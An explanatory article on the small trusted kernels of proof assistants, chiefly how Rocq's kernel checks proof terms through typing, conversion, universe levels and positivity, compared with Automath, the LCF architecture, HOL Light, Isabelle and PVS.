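# Small trusted kernels in proof assistants: what has been verified in Coq and what may stay unverified

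## Proof assistants, proof terms and the kernel

A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs in a form that a machine can check. The user states a theorem in a formal language and builds a proof with the program's help, and the program accepts the theorem only if every step follows by the rules of its logic. Mathematicians use proof assistants for theorems whose proofs are too long or intricate for a referee to check with confidence. Engineers use them to prove that a compiler or an operating system meets its specification. *50 years of proof assistants* (Paulson, 2025) traces one line of these systems back to Edinburgh LCF, which appeared in 1975.

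The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken gave a computer-assisted proof in 1977, but as Paulson recalls, people questioned it because it relied so heavily on ad hoc code. In 2005 Georges Gonthier formalised the theorem in the proof assistant Coq, and the doubts ended. His proof also depended on a computer, but sceptics had less software to trust. Coq lets large programs of any quality search for a proof, and a much smaller program, the kernel, checks whether the result is a proof.

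A formal statement is a sentence in a language with a fixed grammar and an exact meaning for each symbol. "Adding zero to a number changes nothing" becomes `forall n : nat, n + 0 = n`, where `nat` is the type of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the colon means "of type". Human readers have to judge whether that line captures what its author meant, but a program can check whether a given proof establishes it.

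Checking a proof is easier than finding it, roughly as confirming that 83 × 97 = 8051 is easier than finding the factors of 8051. Someone looking for a proof has to choose which earlier theorem to use, which variable to do induction on, and which value to substitute. A finished proof records those choices, so a checker only has to confirm them. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it has a proof. Quite a short program can nevertheless check any first-order proof it is given. Checking may still take a lot of machine time if the proof contains a long calculation, but it takes no ingenuity, so the checking program can stay comparatively simple.

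### Rocq, Gallina, tactics and the kernel

Coq is now called Rocq. Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet began it in 1984 at Inria's Rocquencourt site by implementing a logic called the Calculus of Constructions, which Christine Paulin extended in 1991. According to the developers' page about the Rocq Prover, the old name alluded to the calculus, Coquand and the French rooster, while the new one honours Rocquencourt. Version 9.0, released on 12 March 2025, completed the renaming (Rocq Prover, 2025), and version 9.2 followed on 27 March 2026 (Rocq Prover, 2026).

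Gallina is the language in which Rocq's users write definitions, statements and proofs. The kernel is an OCaml program that checks Gallina expressions. Before the check, other parts of Rocq translate the user's text, with its abbreviations and omitted details, into a plainer core language that the kernel can process. A proof about the language does not establish that the OCaml program implements it correctly, so using "Gallina" and "the kernel" as names for the same trusted core, as people sometimes do, obscures what has been verified.

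Every expression, or term, of Gallina has a type. The term `3` has type `nat`, and a function from numbers to numbers has type `nat -> nat`. The Curry–Howard correspondence turns such a language into a logic by treating a statement as a type and a proof of the statement as a term of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that converts any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof of "for every number n, P(n)" is a function that takes a number and returns a proof of P for that number. `True` is a type with one trivial term, `I`, and `False` is a type that should have no terms. An older manual of the Rocq Prover states the consequence: "All logical judgments in Coq are typing judgments." The kernel checks a proof by checking types, as a compiler for a typed language does when it rejects a program that adds a number to a piece of text, but the kernel's types are far more expressive.

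Most users don't write proof terms by hand. They use tactics, which are programs that build all or part of a term. *Automatic Goal Clone Detection in Rocq* (2025) describes Ltac, the language in which users usually write tactics, as a specialised language for constructing Gallina terms. Some tactics take one small step, while others, such as `lia` for linear arithmetic on integers, run a complex decision procedure. Users can also add their own in OCaml plugins. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) points out that whatever a tactic does internally, it produces a term that the user could have typed directly "if not for the tedium", and the kernel checks that term. A bug in a tactic therefore cannot by itself put an incorrect proof into the system, as the Rocq Prover's *Introduction and Contents* notes.

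### A worked example: n + 0 = n

Rocq's library builds the natural numbers from `0` and a function `S` that takes each number to its successor, so that 2 is `S (S 0)`. It defines addition by recursion on the first argument: `0 + m` computes to `m`, and `S p + m` computes to `S (p + m)`. With these two rules `0 + n = n` holds by computation alone. The mirror image does not. In `n + 0` the first argument is an unknown number, neither rule applies, and the computation gets stuck. The proof needs induction, and this short script of tactics supplies it:

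```
Theorem add_zero : forall n : nat, n + 0 = n.
Proof.
  intro n.
  induction n as [| m IH].
  - reflexivity.
  - simpl. apply f_equal. exact IH.
Qed.
```

The command `Theorem` opens Rocq's *proof mode*, and `Qed` closes it. In between, each tactic works on a goal, a statement the user still has to prove. `intro n` fixes an arbitrary number `n`. `induction` replaces the goal with two: `0 + 0 = 0`, and `S m + 0 = S m` under the hypothesis `IH` that `m + 0 = m`. `reflexivity` closes the first, since both sides compute to 0. In the second, `simpl` computes the left side as far as possible, leaving `S (m + 0) = S m`. A function gives equal results on equal inputs (the library theorem `f_equal`), so it is enough to prove `m + 0 = m`, which is `IH`.

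Rocq now reports that no goals remain, but there is no theorem yet. While the user watched the goals disappear, the tactics were filling in a proof term. Without the arguments that Rocq infers and normally hides, it looks like this:

```
fun n : nat =>
  nat_ind (fun k : nat => k + 0 = k)
    eq_refl
    (fun (m : nat) (IH : m + 0 = m) => f_equal S IH)
    n
```

`nat_ind` is the principle of induction on natural numbers. It takes a property, a proof that 0 has the property, a function that turns a proof for any `m` into a proof for `S m`, and the number to which the conclusion applies. `eq_refl` is the proof that a thing equals itself.

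*A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (2025) stresses that `Qed` is more than an end mark, because it triggers the check of the finished term against the theorem. The tactic script plays no part in this. The kernel works out the type of the term piece by piece:

- The outer `fun n : nat` makes the term a function on numbers, as `forall n : nat` requires.
- For the base case, `nat_ind` requires a proof of `0 + 0 = 0`. The kernel computes `0 + 0` to `0`, and `eq_refl` fits.
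- For the step, the type of `f_equal S IH` is `S (m + 0) = S m`, and the required type is `S m + 0 = S m`. The second rule of addition turns `S m + 0` into `S (m + 0)`, so the two types agree.
- The conclusion for `n` is then `n + 0 = n`, which is what the theorem promised.

The comparison by computation in the middle two steps is called conversion. (A separate test, the guard condition, has already shown that the recursion inside `nat_ind` terminates.) Rocq then stores `add_zero` as a theorem.

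Now suppose that the tactic for the second goal is faulty: it returns `IH` unchanged and reports success. The goals disappear from the screen as before, but the third argument of `nat_ind` is now `fun m IH => IH`. Its result has type `m + 0 = m`, where the kernel requires `S m + 0 = S m`. No computation makes `m` and `S m` the same, so `Qed` fails with a type error and Rocq stores nothing. The kernel rejects the term even though the statement is true, because it checks whether this term proves this statement.

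Anyone with Rocq installed can see the kernel reject a bad proof term. The tactic `exact_no_check` accepts whatever term the user gives it and, to save time, leaves the checking to the kernel. An example in the Rocq Prover manual uses it on the goal `False` with `I`, the trivial proof of `True`. Rocq displays "No more goals.", but at `Qed` the kernel rejects the term because it has type `True` instead of `False`.

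A prover that accepted its tactics' reports of success without checking the proof would lack this protection. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, the documentation of a small teaching prover, describes a 2026 audit of a sister project, Lambda Lab. The audit found four defects that together let Lambda Lab report a finished proof of Peirce's law when it had none, because the software treated the tactic layer's report of success as final. In response, Peano Lab's developers stored the user's original statement where the tactics cannot alter it and made the prover check every finished proof against that copy. Their tests now swap the goal for an easier one, or forge a state with no goals left for the statement 0 = 1, and confirm that the final check fails.

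### Soundness, completeness, consistency and the trusted base

A checker is sound if every proof it accepts really is a proof by the rules of the logic. A soundness bug is a fault that breaks this and lets through a "proof" of something false. A checker is complete if it accepts every correct proof. A program that rejected everything would be perfectly sound and of no use to anyone. Incompleteness costs users time, since they must rephrase proofs that were fine to begin with, but it gives nobody a false theorem. (Logicians also call a logic complete when it proves every true statement. That is a different property, and the logic of Rocq does not have it.)

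A logic is consistent if its rules yield no proof of `False`. Every other statement would follow from such a proof. A user who adds `0 = 1` to Rocq as an axiom can prove `False`, and the kernel that accepts the proof is working as designed. Even if the logic is consistent, a bug in the program that implements it can let through a proof of `False`. Sozeau (2021), in *Touring the MetaCoq Project*, reports that nobody had found an inconsistency in Coq's implemented rules in thirty years, leaving aside new axioms, but that at least once a year users reported a proof of `False` that Coq had accepted because of a programming error.

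The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for an accepted proof to be trustworthy. Sozeau divides it into a trusted theory base, the mathematical foundations, and a trusted code base, the software. The kernel is the largest concern in the code base, but it also depends on the hardware it runs on and the OCaml compiler. Sozeau adds that the developers have never had to blame the compiler for an inconsistency. *Coq Coq Codet!* (Sozeau, Forster and colleagues, 2019) includes a diagram of an idealised Coq in which parsing is also trusted. If Rocq misreads a statement, the kernel will correctly check a proof of the wrong one. The diagram also treats extraction as trusted, which is the translation of Gallina programs into languages such as OCaml so that people can run them. Tactics, plugins and the inference of omitted types are all untrusted.

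The Rocq Prover manual calls this separation the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. The criterion is that the trusted code should stay small and well delimited, however complex the rest of the system becomes.

Coq's kernel is small only relative to the whole system. In 2019 Sozeau and colleagues counted 200,000 lines of OCaml in Coq, about 9 per cent of them (18,000) in the kernel. In 2021 Sozeau put the kernel at around 20,000 lines of OCaml, plus around 10,000 lines of C for a virtual machine that speeds up conversion. The whole system has grown since. Debian's *coq-core.opam* page lists 239,908 lines of OCaml-family code and 2,644 of C for version 9.1.0, and Open Hub's *languages summary* has nearly the same totals. Neither source counts the kernel separately, and both totals are hard to reconcile with 10,000 lines of C in the kernel alone. By comparison,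 the whole trusted checker of Peano Lab is 234 lines of Python, and a careful reader can check it in an afternoon. Coq's 18,000 lines of optimised OCaml are much harder to check by reading, which is the first reason to prove the kernel correct by machine.

### The kernel that runs and the checker with a proof

*Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (Sozeau, Forster and colleagues, 2024) presents a separate checker, written in Coq and proved sound and complete for most of the language, on the assumption that the underlying theory is itself sound. No such proof covers the older OCaml kernel that runs when a user types `Qed`. On their page about Rocq's foundations, the developers write that the Rocq Prover "is based on the formal verification of its type theory implementation", which could easily suggest that this kernel has been verified. Their next sentence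 refers more exactly to "alternative certified proof checkers", meaning checkers separate from the kernel.

The programs that search for proofs need no verification, whatever the scale of the development. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes more than 1.2 million lines of Rocq that AI agents wrote. Nobody has to trust most of those lines as long as the final theorem is the intended one and the kernel is sound. In developments of that size, a great deal of untrusted work depends on the unverified OCaml kernel.

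## Two ways to confine trust: proof objects and protected theorems

Rocq builds a proof term for every theorem, and its kernel checks the term. Another family of proof assistants stores no proofs. With either design, users can run any search program without having to trust it. Both designs grew out of work around 1970, when Nicolaas de Bruijn in Eindhoven and Robin Milner, first at Stanford and then in Edinburgh, built programs to check formal reasoning.

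### Automath and the de Bruijn criterion

De Bruijn's Automath project began in 1966. De Bruijn (1980), in *A Survey of the Project Automath*, says it aimed to develop a way of writing whole mathematical theories so precisely that a computer could verify them by formal operations on the text, without interpreting it. Geuvers and Nederpelt (2022), in *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath*, call it the first theorem prover, although it did not look for proofs. The user had to justify every small step before the program could check it.

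An Automath text, which de Bruijn calls a book, is a sequence of lines. Each line has a context, the list of variables and assumptions in force. A line either defines a new name in terms of older ones or introduces the name as a primitive, without a definition. Automath treats propositions as types, as Rocq later would, so a definition whose type is a proposition is a theorem with its proof, and a primitive of such a type is an axiom. The checker confirms that the types match and that each line uses only names introduced earlier, which rules out circular reasoning. The language has hardly any built-in logic, so an author who rejects the law of excluded middle can leave that axiom out.

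In the early 1970s L. S. van Benthem Jutting translated all of Edmund Landau's textbook *Grundlagen der Analysis* into Automath, following Landau in every detail. De Bruijn's *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance* calls the test completely successful. De Bruijn thought it very important that the formal text grew only in proportion to the original, because in a bad system it can grow exponentially. Speed was never a problem, but memory was. Wiedijk's *Automath* offers a modern checker in C for two of the Automath languages, so a reader who distrusts the original program can use another.

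In *The Impact of the Lambda Calculus in Logic and Computer Science* (1997), Henk Barendregt turned this possibility into a requirement. He asked that proof objects be public and that a reasonably simple program be able to check them. He added that "One should be able to verify the program for this proof-checker 'by hand'" (reproduced in pqnelson's *On Kernel Size*). Barendregt named this the de Bruijn criterion. A proof assistant satisfies it if it emits a proof object for each theorem and a small independent program can check that object. The Rocq manual gives a looser version, which calls for a small and well-delimited trusted core but does not mention proof objects.

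"Reasonably simple" does not specify a size. Pqnelson estimates that a program of up to 441 lines could be free of bugs, assuming 20 bugs per 1,000 lines. But at that rate 441 lines would contain about nine bugs on average, so the figure is hardly a safe limit. It may be more useful to compare the checker's length with that of the proofs it checks. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) recalls J Moore's remark that the prover NQTHM was longer than all the proofs it had checked put together until Shankar used it on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Before then, anyone who wanted to believe everything it had checked would have done better to read the proofs than the program.

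### Edinburgh LCF and the protected type of theorems

Milner's first system, Stanford LCF (logic of computable functions), dates from 1972. Users gave commands that split a goal into subgoals, and the program stored the growing proof as a tree. Gordon (2015) writes in *Tactics for mechanized reasoning* that users could not add their own commands and that large proofs exhausted the computer's memory of about 1 MB. Milner designed the successor, Edinburgh LCF, to carry out the steps of a proof but keep only the resulting theorem. Gordon, quoted in Paulson's *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022), compared this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the earlier parts of a proof to make room for the later ones.

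Without a stored proof, something else has to stop a user's program from simply declaring a formula to be a theorem. Milner used an abstract data type, a type whose values any part of a program can hold and pass around but can create only through a fixed set of operations. In the LCF architecture theorems form such a type, and the operations that create them are the axioms and inference rules of the logic. The type checker of the programming language enforces the restriction. Milner designed a language, ML, for the purpose. Here is the idea in OCaml, a descendant of ML, for a toy logic with "implies" as its only connective:

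```
type formula =
  | Atom of string
  | Implies of formula * formula

module Kernel : sig
  type thm
  val axiom_k : formula -> formula -> thm
  val mp      : thm -> thm -> thm
  val concl   : thm -> formula
end = struct
  type thm = Theorem of formula
  let axiom_k p q = Theorem (Implies (p, Implies (q, p)))
  let mp (Theorem a) (Theorem b) =
    match a with
    | Implies (p, q) when p = b -> Theorem q
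    | _ -> failwith "mp: premises do not fit"
  let concl (Theorem p) = p
end
open Kernel
```

The lines between `sig` and the first `end` list everything that code outside the module may use. They include the type `thm` but not the constructor `Theorem` that makes its values. `axiom_k` takes any two formulas p and q and produces the axiom "p implies (q implies p)". The only inference rule, `mp`, is modus ponens. It takes the theorems "p implies q" and "p" and produces the theorem "q", or stops with an error if its inputs don't have those forms. `concl` returns a theorem's statement.

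A user can now extend the system without touching the kernel. This function takes any theorem `t`, stating p, and derives "q implies p":

```
let weaken q t = mp (axiom_k (concl t) q) t
```

If the user swaps the two arguments of `axiom_k` by mistake, the axiom becomes "q implies (p implies q)". `mp` then compares q with p, and unless they are the same formula, the program stops with an error instead of producing a false theorem. The user also can't skip the rules by writing `Theorem (Atom "0 = 1")`, because the compiler finds no constructor of that name outside the module and rejects the line. Every value of type `thm` therefore results from a chain of axioms and rules, even though nobody has recorded the chain.

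Tactics work backwards from the goal. In Milner's definition, a tactic takes a goal and returns a list of subgoals together with a function, the validation, that converts theorems for the subgoals into a theorem for the goal. For a proof by induction, the tactic returns the base case and the step, and the validation applies the rule of induction to the two theorems. A faulty tactic may return subgoals that nobody can prove, or a validation that fails or yields a theorem other than the one the user asked for. The validation can make a theorem only by calling the kernel's operations, so any result it returns is a theorem, but the user still has to compare it with the goal. Gordon quotes Milner's 1984 summary that users can write tactics, "even invalid ones", with great freedom and still generate only theorems. A goal and a theorem consist of the same data, a list of assumptions and a formula,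 and differ only in type. An empty list of goals is not a value of type `thm`, so a false report of success like the one in Lambda Lab yields no theorem.

### What a sceptic can recheck

Paulson argues that the LCF architecture is an alternative to the de Bruijn criterion, although people often treat it as a case of the criterion because both designs have a small trusted core. An LCF-style proof leaves no object for an independent checker to check, so a sceptic has to trust the kernel that ran. Paulson is right under Barendregt's definition, which requires independent checking. An LCF kernel would qualify under the Rocq manual's looser wording, so the disagreement is partly about how the criterion is defined. The two designs can also be combined. Pollack recommends writing the small independent checker in LCF style, to reduce the number of lines on which its correctness depends. He adds that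 a proof tool can in principle write out the full derivation that its tactics produce. An LCF-style system that did this would also meet the criterion.

Paulson also warns against confusing the two uses of types. In Rocq, a statement is a type of the logic, so each theorem has its own type. Theorems in an LCF-style system all have the type `thm`, whatever they state. This type belongs to the programming language and is unrelated to the Curry–Howard correspondence.

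The original reason for discarding proofs was to save memory, and Paulson finds that it is still not hard to run out, because proofs have grown as fast as computers. He notes that Coq's users have many tricks for keeping proof objects small. The blog Mathematics and Computation (2016) points out that Coq stores proofs only in an implicit form. In the proof of `n + 0 = n`, for instance, the term `f_equal S IH` does not record the computation that turns `S m + 0` into `S (m + 0)`, so the kernel repeats that computation at every check. Pollack observes that the more a proof object omits, the easier it is to store and send, but the more the checker has to reconstruct. Repeating the computation can take too long to be practical, while a proof that recorded every step might be too long to use. An independent checker for Rocq therefore has to implement conversion as well, which makes it larger than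 a program that only checks recorded steps.

A sceptic who has a proof object can write his own checker and trust only that checker and the logic, whereas the user of an LCF-style system can only rerun the proof script. Pollack suggested compiling the kernel with several compilers and running it on several kinds of machine. This guards against faults in any one compiler or machine, but a mistake in the kernel's own code would recur every time. The LCF architecture also depends on the programming language's type system, because a loophole there would let code outside the kernel make values of type `thm`. Pollack suspected that even Standard ML, which has a formal definition, was too complicated for anyone to establish with full confidence that it had no such loophole.

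An LCF-style decision procedure has to reach every conclusion through the kernel's rules. Gordon reports that such procedures were usually harder to write than direct ones and sometimes slow, and that after at least twenty years people still disagreed about whether the assurance was worth the extra effort and lost speed.

### Rocq, Lean, HOL Light, Isabelle and PVS

Rocq descends from both Automath and LCF. Geuvers and Nederpelt trace its Calculus of Constructions back to Automath. Its tactics come from Milner. Gordon writes that Coquand and Huet built their first implementation on the code of Edinburgh LCF but changed the validations to return representations of proofs instead of theorems. Rocq satisfies the de Bruijn criterion, although the kernel that normally checks its proof terms is much too large to verify by hand. Paulson observes that the proof assistant Lean uses essentially the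 same logic. Lean also builds proof terms and checks them with a kernel.

HOL Light and Isabelle follow the LCF architecture. HOL Light belongs to a family of systems that Gordon started from the code of an LCF successor in Cambridge. Its kernel is small enough that researchers have verified versions of it. Paulson wrote Isabelle as a generic prover in which users could define their own logics. In 1997, Pollack objected that Isabelle's kernel included higher-order unification, a complex search for substitutions that make two expressions match.

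PVS, developed at the research institute SRI in the early 1990s, has no kernel. Its commands call powerful built-in algorithms, and the system accepts their results without checking them. Gordon says that proving theorems in PVS required less human effort than with Milner's approach. But users have to trust every one of those algorithms, because a mistake in any of them can lead PVS to accept a false statement as a theorem.

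### The argument in five premises

Why should anyone believe a theorem without knowing how the proof came about? Pollack divides the problem in two: whether something is a derivation in a given logic, and whether the formula at the end means what its author claims. Spelled out for a system with a kernel, the argument has five premises:

1. Every theorem that the system accepts has passed the kernel.
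2. The kernel implements the rules of its logic correctly.
3. The logic is consistent.
4. The compiler, the runtime system and the hardware run the kernel faithfully.
5. The formal statement says what its author meant.

The conclusion is that the claim holds, no matter how the proof was found. None of the premises is about the search, so the argument is the same whether the proof came from a mathematician, a decision procedure or a language model.

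Premise 1 fails if a theorem can enter the library without the kernel checking it, for example through an option that turns checking off. An error anywhere in the large untrusted part of the system can then put a false statement into the library, even if the kernel is perfect. Pollack holds that a checker can accept a theorem only by checking a proof of it, and he rejects even a cryptographic signature from another tool as a substitute.

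If premise 2 fails and the kernel departs from the rules of its logic, it can accept a term or an inference that the rules forbid. Its acceptance of a proof is then no evidence that a derivation exists. At worst, the kernel accepts a proof of `False`, from which anything can be proved. A program that tries many candidate proofs may trigger the fault by accident, even if nobody means to exploit it.

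If the logic is inconsistent or the axioms are contradictory, even a faultless kernel will accept a proof of `False`, and so will a second checker for the same logic. De Bruijn saw little hope of a final answer about whether mathematical foundations are dependable, and he did not think a system could help by confirming its own dependability. He wrote that if we doubt a narrator's story, we should look for support from a different person.

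Premise 3 also doesn't guarantee that every theorem is true, because a consistent logic can prove false statements. Consistency is enough for a theorem saying that every number passes some test that a program can carry out. If a number failed, the logic could prove the failure by running the test, and combining that with the theorem would give a proof of `False`. But a consistent logic can prove that some number fails such a test even when every number passes. For theorems of that kind, the argument needs the stronger premise that whatever the logic proves is true.

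Premise 4 concerns whether the machine runs the kernel as written. A compiler can mistranslate correct code, and a memory fault can turn a rejection into an acceptance. Pollack thinks such a fault is unlikely to make a checker accept a bad proof, and he finds it "incredible" that independent platforms would agree on the same mistake. However, he doubts that verification could ever remove the worry completely. A proof that the compiler and the processor are correct would be too long to read, so checking it would require a proof checker, whose reliability was the original question. The proof would also be about a model of the hardware, and only physics and experiment connect that model to the chip.

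When only premise 5 fails, the theorem is true and the proof is sound, but the theorem is about something else. For example, `n + 0 = 0` is a valid theorem in a file that redefines `+` as multiplication. Pollack advises reading the statement, the assumptions it uses and every definition it depends on, directly or indirectly, rather than the proof. The reader also depends on the software that displays formulas, as well as on the parser. Paulson considers wrong definitions and statements the most important concern that remains after checking. Mathematicians mostly start from established definitions, but someone who formalises a real-world problem has to invent them, and he complains that security proofs have often used dubious models chosen to favour the desired result. The kernel cannot detect a wrong definition, and neither design uses the high-level script that the user wrote. Paulson therefore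 wants scripts that people can read, because they may notice a wrong definition when the steps of a proof depart from the expected reasoning.

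## What the Rocq kernel checks

The toy OCaml kernel above has one axiom scheme and one inference rule, and it compares formulas symbol by symbol. Rocq's kernel checks terms of a full programming language, and to compare two types it often has to run the programs inside them. The kernel also tests new data types and recursive functions, because some harmless-looking definitions would allow a proof of `False`.

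### Typing

The kernel's basic judgement has the form `Γ ⊢ t : T`. The context `Γ` lists the variables in scope with their types, and the judgement means that in this context the term `t` has type `T`. A global list of everything the kernel has accepted so far stays in the background. The Rocq Prover manual gives about twenty rules for deriving such judgements, before it comes to data types. Three of them do most of the work in a typical proof:

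```
Functions      Γ ⊢ (forall x : T, U) : s     Γ, x : T ⊢ t : U
               ----------------------------------------------
               Γ ⊢ (fun x : T => t) : forall x : T, U

Application    Γ ⊢ f : forall x : T, U       Γ ⊢ a : T
               ----------------------------------------------
               Γ ⊢ f a : U[x := a]

Cumulativity   Γ ⊢ t : T     Γ ⊢ U : s     Γ ⊢ T ≤ U
               ----------------------------------------------
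               Γ ⊢ t : U
```

The judgement below each line follows from those above it. The letter `s` stands for a sort, which is a type whose members are themselves types. In words:

- Functions: suppose that `t` has type `U` whenever `x` has type `T`. Then the function that takes `x` to `t` has type "for every `x` of type `T`, `U`", provided that this expression is a proper type.
- Application: if `f` has type "for every `x` of type `T`, `U`" and `a` has type `T`, then `f a` has the type `U` with `a` in place of `x`.
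- Cumulativity: if `t` has type `T`, and `T` is a subtype of the type `U`, then `t` also has type `U`.

The theorem `add_zero` from the first section has type `forall n : nat, n + 0 = n`. By the application rule, `add_zero 5` has type `5 + 0 = 5`, so applying a general theorem to a number proves it for that number. The term `fun n : nat => add_zero (S n)` uses both the application rule and the function rule. With `n : nat` in the context, `S n` is a number, so `add_zero (S n)` proves `S n + 0 = S n`. By the function rule, the whole term proves `forall n : nat, S n + 0 = S n`.

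The main sorts are `Prop` for statements, `Set` for ordinary data types such as `nat`, and an infinite series `Type(1)`, `Type(2)`, ... for larger types. Each is a subtype of the next, so `nat`, which has type `Set`, also has type `Type(5)`. One function type is a subtype of another if their argument types are equal and the first's result type is a subtype of the second's. Types that are equal by computation are subtypes of each other, so a proof of `5 + 0 = 5` is also a proof of `5 = 5`.

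As Sozeau explains, each form of term has exactly one typing rule, while the cumulativity rule can apply to a term of any form. The kernel can therefore pick the typing rule from the term's outermost form. It applies cumulativity only where it has computed one type and the context requires another, such as when it checks a function's argument.

Whether the kernel accepts a term can depend on the local definitions in its context. The kernel accepts `let A := True in (fun a : A => 42) I`, where `I` is the trivial proof of `True`, because it can replace `A` with `True` while checking the inner application. It rejects `(fun A => (fun a : A => 42) I) True`, which looks equivalent, because it must check the inner application for an arbitrary `A`, and `I` has type `True`.

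### Conversion

Two terms are convertible if computation can turn them into the same term. Rocq Prover documentation lists the permitted steps:

| Step | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| beta | puts an argument into a function's body | `(fun x => S x) 0` becomes `S 0` |
| delta | replaces a name by its definition | `two` becomes `S (S 0)`, if the user defined it so |
| zeta | removes a `let` | `let x := 0 in S x` becomes `S 0` |
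| match | selects the branch for a constructor | a match on `S 0` continues with the branch for `S` |
| fix | unfolds a recursive function once | `0 + n` starts to compute |
| eta | wraps a function in `fun` | `f` becomes `fun x => f x` |

As the first section showed, `0 + n = n` holds by computation alone, but `n + 0 = n` does not. The kernel therefore accepts `eq_refl` as a proof of the first equation and rejects it for the second. The `Fail` command succeeds if the command after it fails.

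```
Definition left_zero (n : nat) : 0 + n = n := eq_refl.
Fail Definition right_zero (n : nat) : n + 0 = n := eq_refl.
```

The sign `+` abbreviates this recursive function, in which `O` is the constructor for zero:

```
fix add (x y : nat) {struct x} : nat :=
  match x with
  | O => y
  | S x' => S (add x' y)
  end
```

The kernel reduces `0 + n` to `n` by replacing `+` with its definition, unfolding the function, substituting the arguments `0` and `n`, and selecting the branch for `O`. For `n + 0`, it replaces `+` with its definition but then stops, because it unfolds a `fix` only when the decreasing argument starts with a constructor. The annotation `{struct x}` marks the first argument as the decreasing one, and in `n + 0` that argument is the variable `n`.

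*A relaxation of Coq’s guard condition* (Boutillier, 2012) shows that without this restriction, the kernel might never finish a comparison. A function `double` that calls itself on the predecessor of its argument would unfold on a variable `x` into a `match` containing another call to `double`, which would unfold in the same way, without end.

According to *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues, 2020), a type A is a subtype of B if the two reduce to terms that match, apart from the names of bound variables and permitted differences between sorts. The names hardly matter inside the kernel, because it stores each bound variable as a number that counts the binders between the variable and its own binder. `fun x => x` and `fun y => y` therefore have the same internal form.

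To compare two terms, the kernel by default reduces each one only until its outermost form is clear, compares the two forms, and then compares the corresponding parts in the same way. Reducing both terms completely before comparing them would waste a lot of work when the terms are large. If both terms start with the same defined name, the kernel compares the arguments first and unfolds the name only if the arguments differ. For example, to compare `fact (5 + 5)` with `fact 10`, where `fact` is the factorial function, it only has to confirm that `5 + 5` and `10` agree. Computing the two factorials would produce numbers with 3,628,800 copies of `S` each.

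Reduction terminates and its order does not affect the result, so such shortcuts change only the running time, though that can determine whether a check is practical.

### Universes

Types are terms, so they need types too. The simplest plan, a single type `Type` of all types, including itself, makes the logic inconsistent, as Jean-Yves Girard showed in 1972. His proof adapts the Burali-Forti paradox of set theory, in which the collection of all well-orderings would itself have a well-ordering longer than any in the collection.

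Antonius Hurkens found a much shorter version in 1995. Write `P X` for `X -> Prop`, the type of predicates on `X`. Hurkens starts from this type:

```
U := forall X : Type, (P (P X) -> X) -> P (P X)
```

An element of `U` is a function that accepts any type `X`. If `Type` contains every type, including `U`, then an element of `U` can take `U` itself as an argument. Hurkens uses this self-application to define functions from `P (P U)` to `U` and back, and a few more definitions lead to a proof of `False`.

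Rocq blocks the argument by giving types levels, called universes. `Type(i)` belongs to `Type(i+1)` and not to itself. A type that quantifies over everything in `Type(i)`, as `U` does, must be at level `i+1` or higher. Applying an element of `U` to `U` requires `U` to be at level `i` or lower. Together, these requirements imply `i+1 ≤ i`, which is impossible, so the kernel rejects the term.

Users normally write `Type` without a number. Rocq then creates a new level variable and collects constraints of the forms `i < j`, `i ≤ j` and `i = j`. The levels are consistent if some choice of whole numbers satisfies all the constraints. To check this without finding the numbers, the kernel keeps a graph with the level variables as nodes and the constraints as arrows, and it rejects any new constraint that would close a cycle containing a strict `<`. A cycle made only of `≤` is harmless, because equal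 numbers satisfy it. Sozeau and colleagues report that, because the graph can be large, the kernel uses an algorithm that looks for cycles incrementally as constraints arrive.

A small example from the Rocq Prover manual produces the error message:

```
Fail Definition id : Set := forall X : Set, X -> X.
```

The right-hand side quantifies over all of `Set` and so belongs one level higher. Rocq reports a universe inconsistency, "Cannot enforce Set+1 <= Set".

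`Prop` is exempt from this rule. The statement `forall P : Prop, P -> P` quantifies over all statements, including itself, and is still in `Prop`, so `Prop` is called impredicative. `Set` used to be impredicative too, but the developers changed the default to keep it compatible with the law of excluded middle. A command-line option restores the old behaviour and makes the kernel accept the definition of `id`.

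### Inductive types and the positivity condition

A user defines an inductive type by listing its constructors. For example, `nat` is the smallest type that contains `O` and contains `S n` whenever it contains `n`. This definition is circular because `S` takes an argument of type `nat`, but in this case the circularity is safe.

To rule out unsafe circularity, the kernel checks that each constructor of a new inductive type satisfies the positivity condition. The new type may be the type of a constructor's argument, or the result type of a function passed as an argument, but it may not occur to the left of an arrow inside an argument's type. For example, the kernel accepts a tree whose nodes have one child for every natural number, because the node constructor's argument has type `nat -> tree`. The new type may also occur inside another inductive type under similar conditions, as in a tree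 whose nodes hold a list of trees.

The following type breaks the rule. It is an example from the Rocq Prover manual, renamed and shortened. The attribute in the first line turns off the check that would otherwise reject the type.

```
#[bypass_check(positivity)]
Inductive Liar : Prop := liar (f : Liar -> False).

Definition no_liar : Liar -> False :=
  fun x => match x with liar f => f x end.

Definition contradiction : False := no_liar (liar no_liar).
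```

A proof of `Liar` is a refutation of `Liar` wrapped in a constructor. Given such a proof `x`, the function `no_liar` takes out the refutation `f` and applies it to `x`, which gives a proof of `False`, so `no_liar` refutes `Liar`. But wrapping `no_liar` in the constructor gives a proof of `Liar`, and applying `no_liar` to that proof gives a proof of `False`. Every line after the type definition follows the ordinary typing rules, and the code contains no recursive function or misuse of universes.

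The kernel also rejects a type `A` with a constructor of type `((A -> Prop) -> Prop) -> A`, in which `A` is to the left of two arrows, though the reason is less obvious. Thierry Coquand and Christine Paulin showed in 1990 that this type leads to a contradiction through Cantor's diagonal argument. The constructor can be used to define a function `f` that maps different predicates on `A` to different elements of `A`. Let `d` be the predicate that holds of `f s` exactly when `s` does not hold of `f s`. Then `d` holds of `f d` exactly when it does not. The argument depends on `Prop` being impredicative, so types like `A` and an impredicative `Prop` are unsafe together, even though each may be safe alone.

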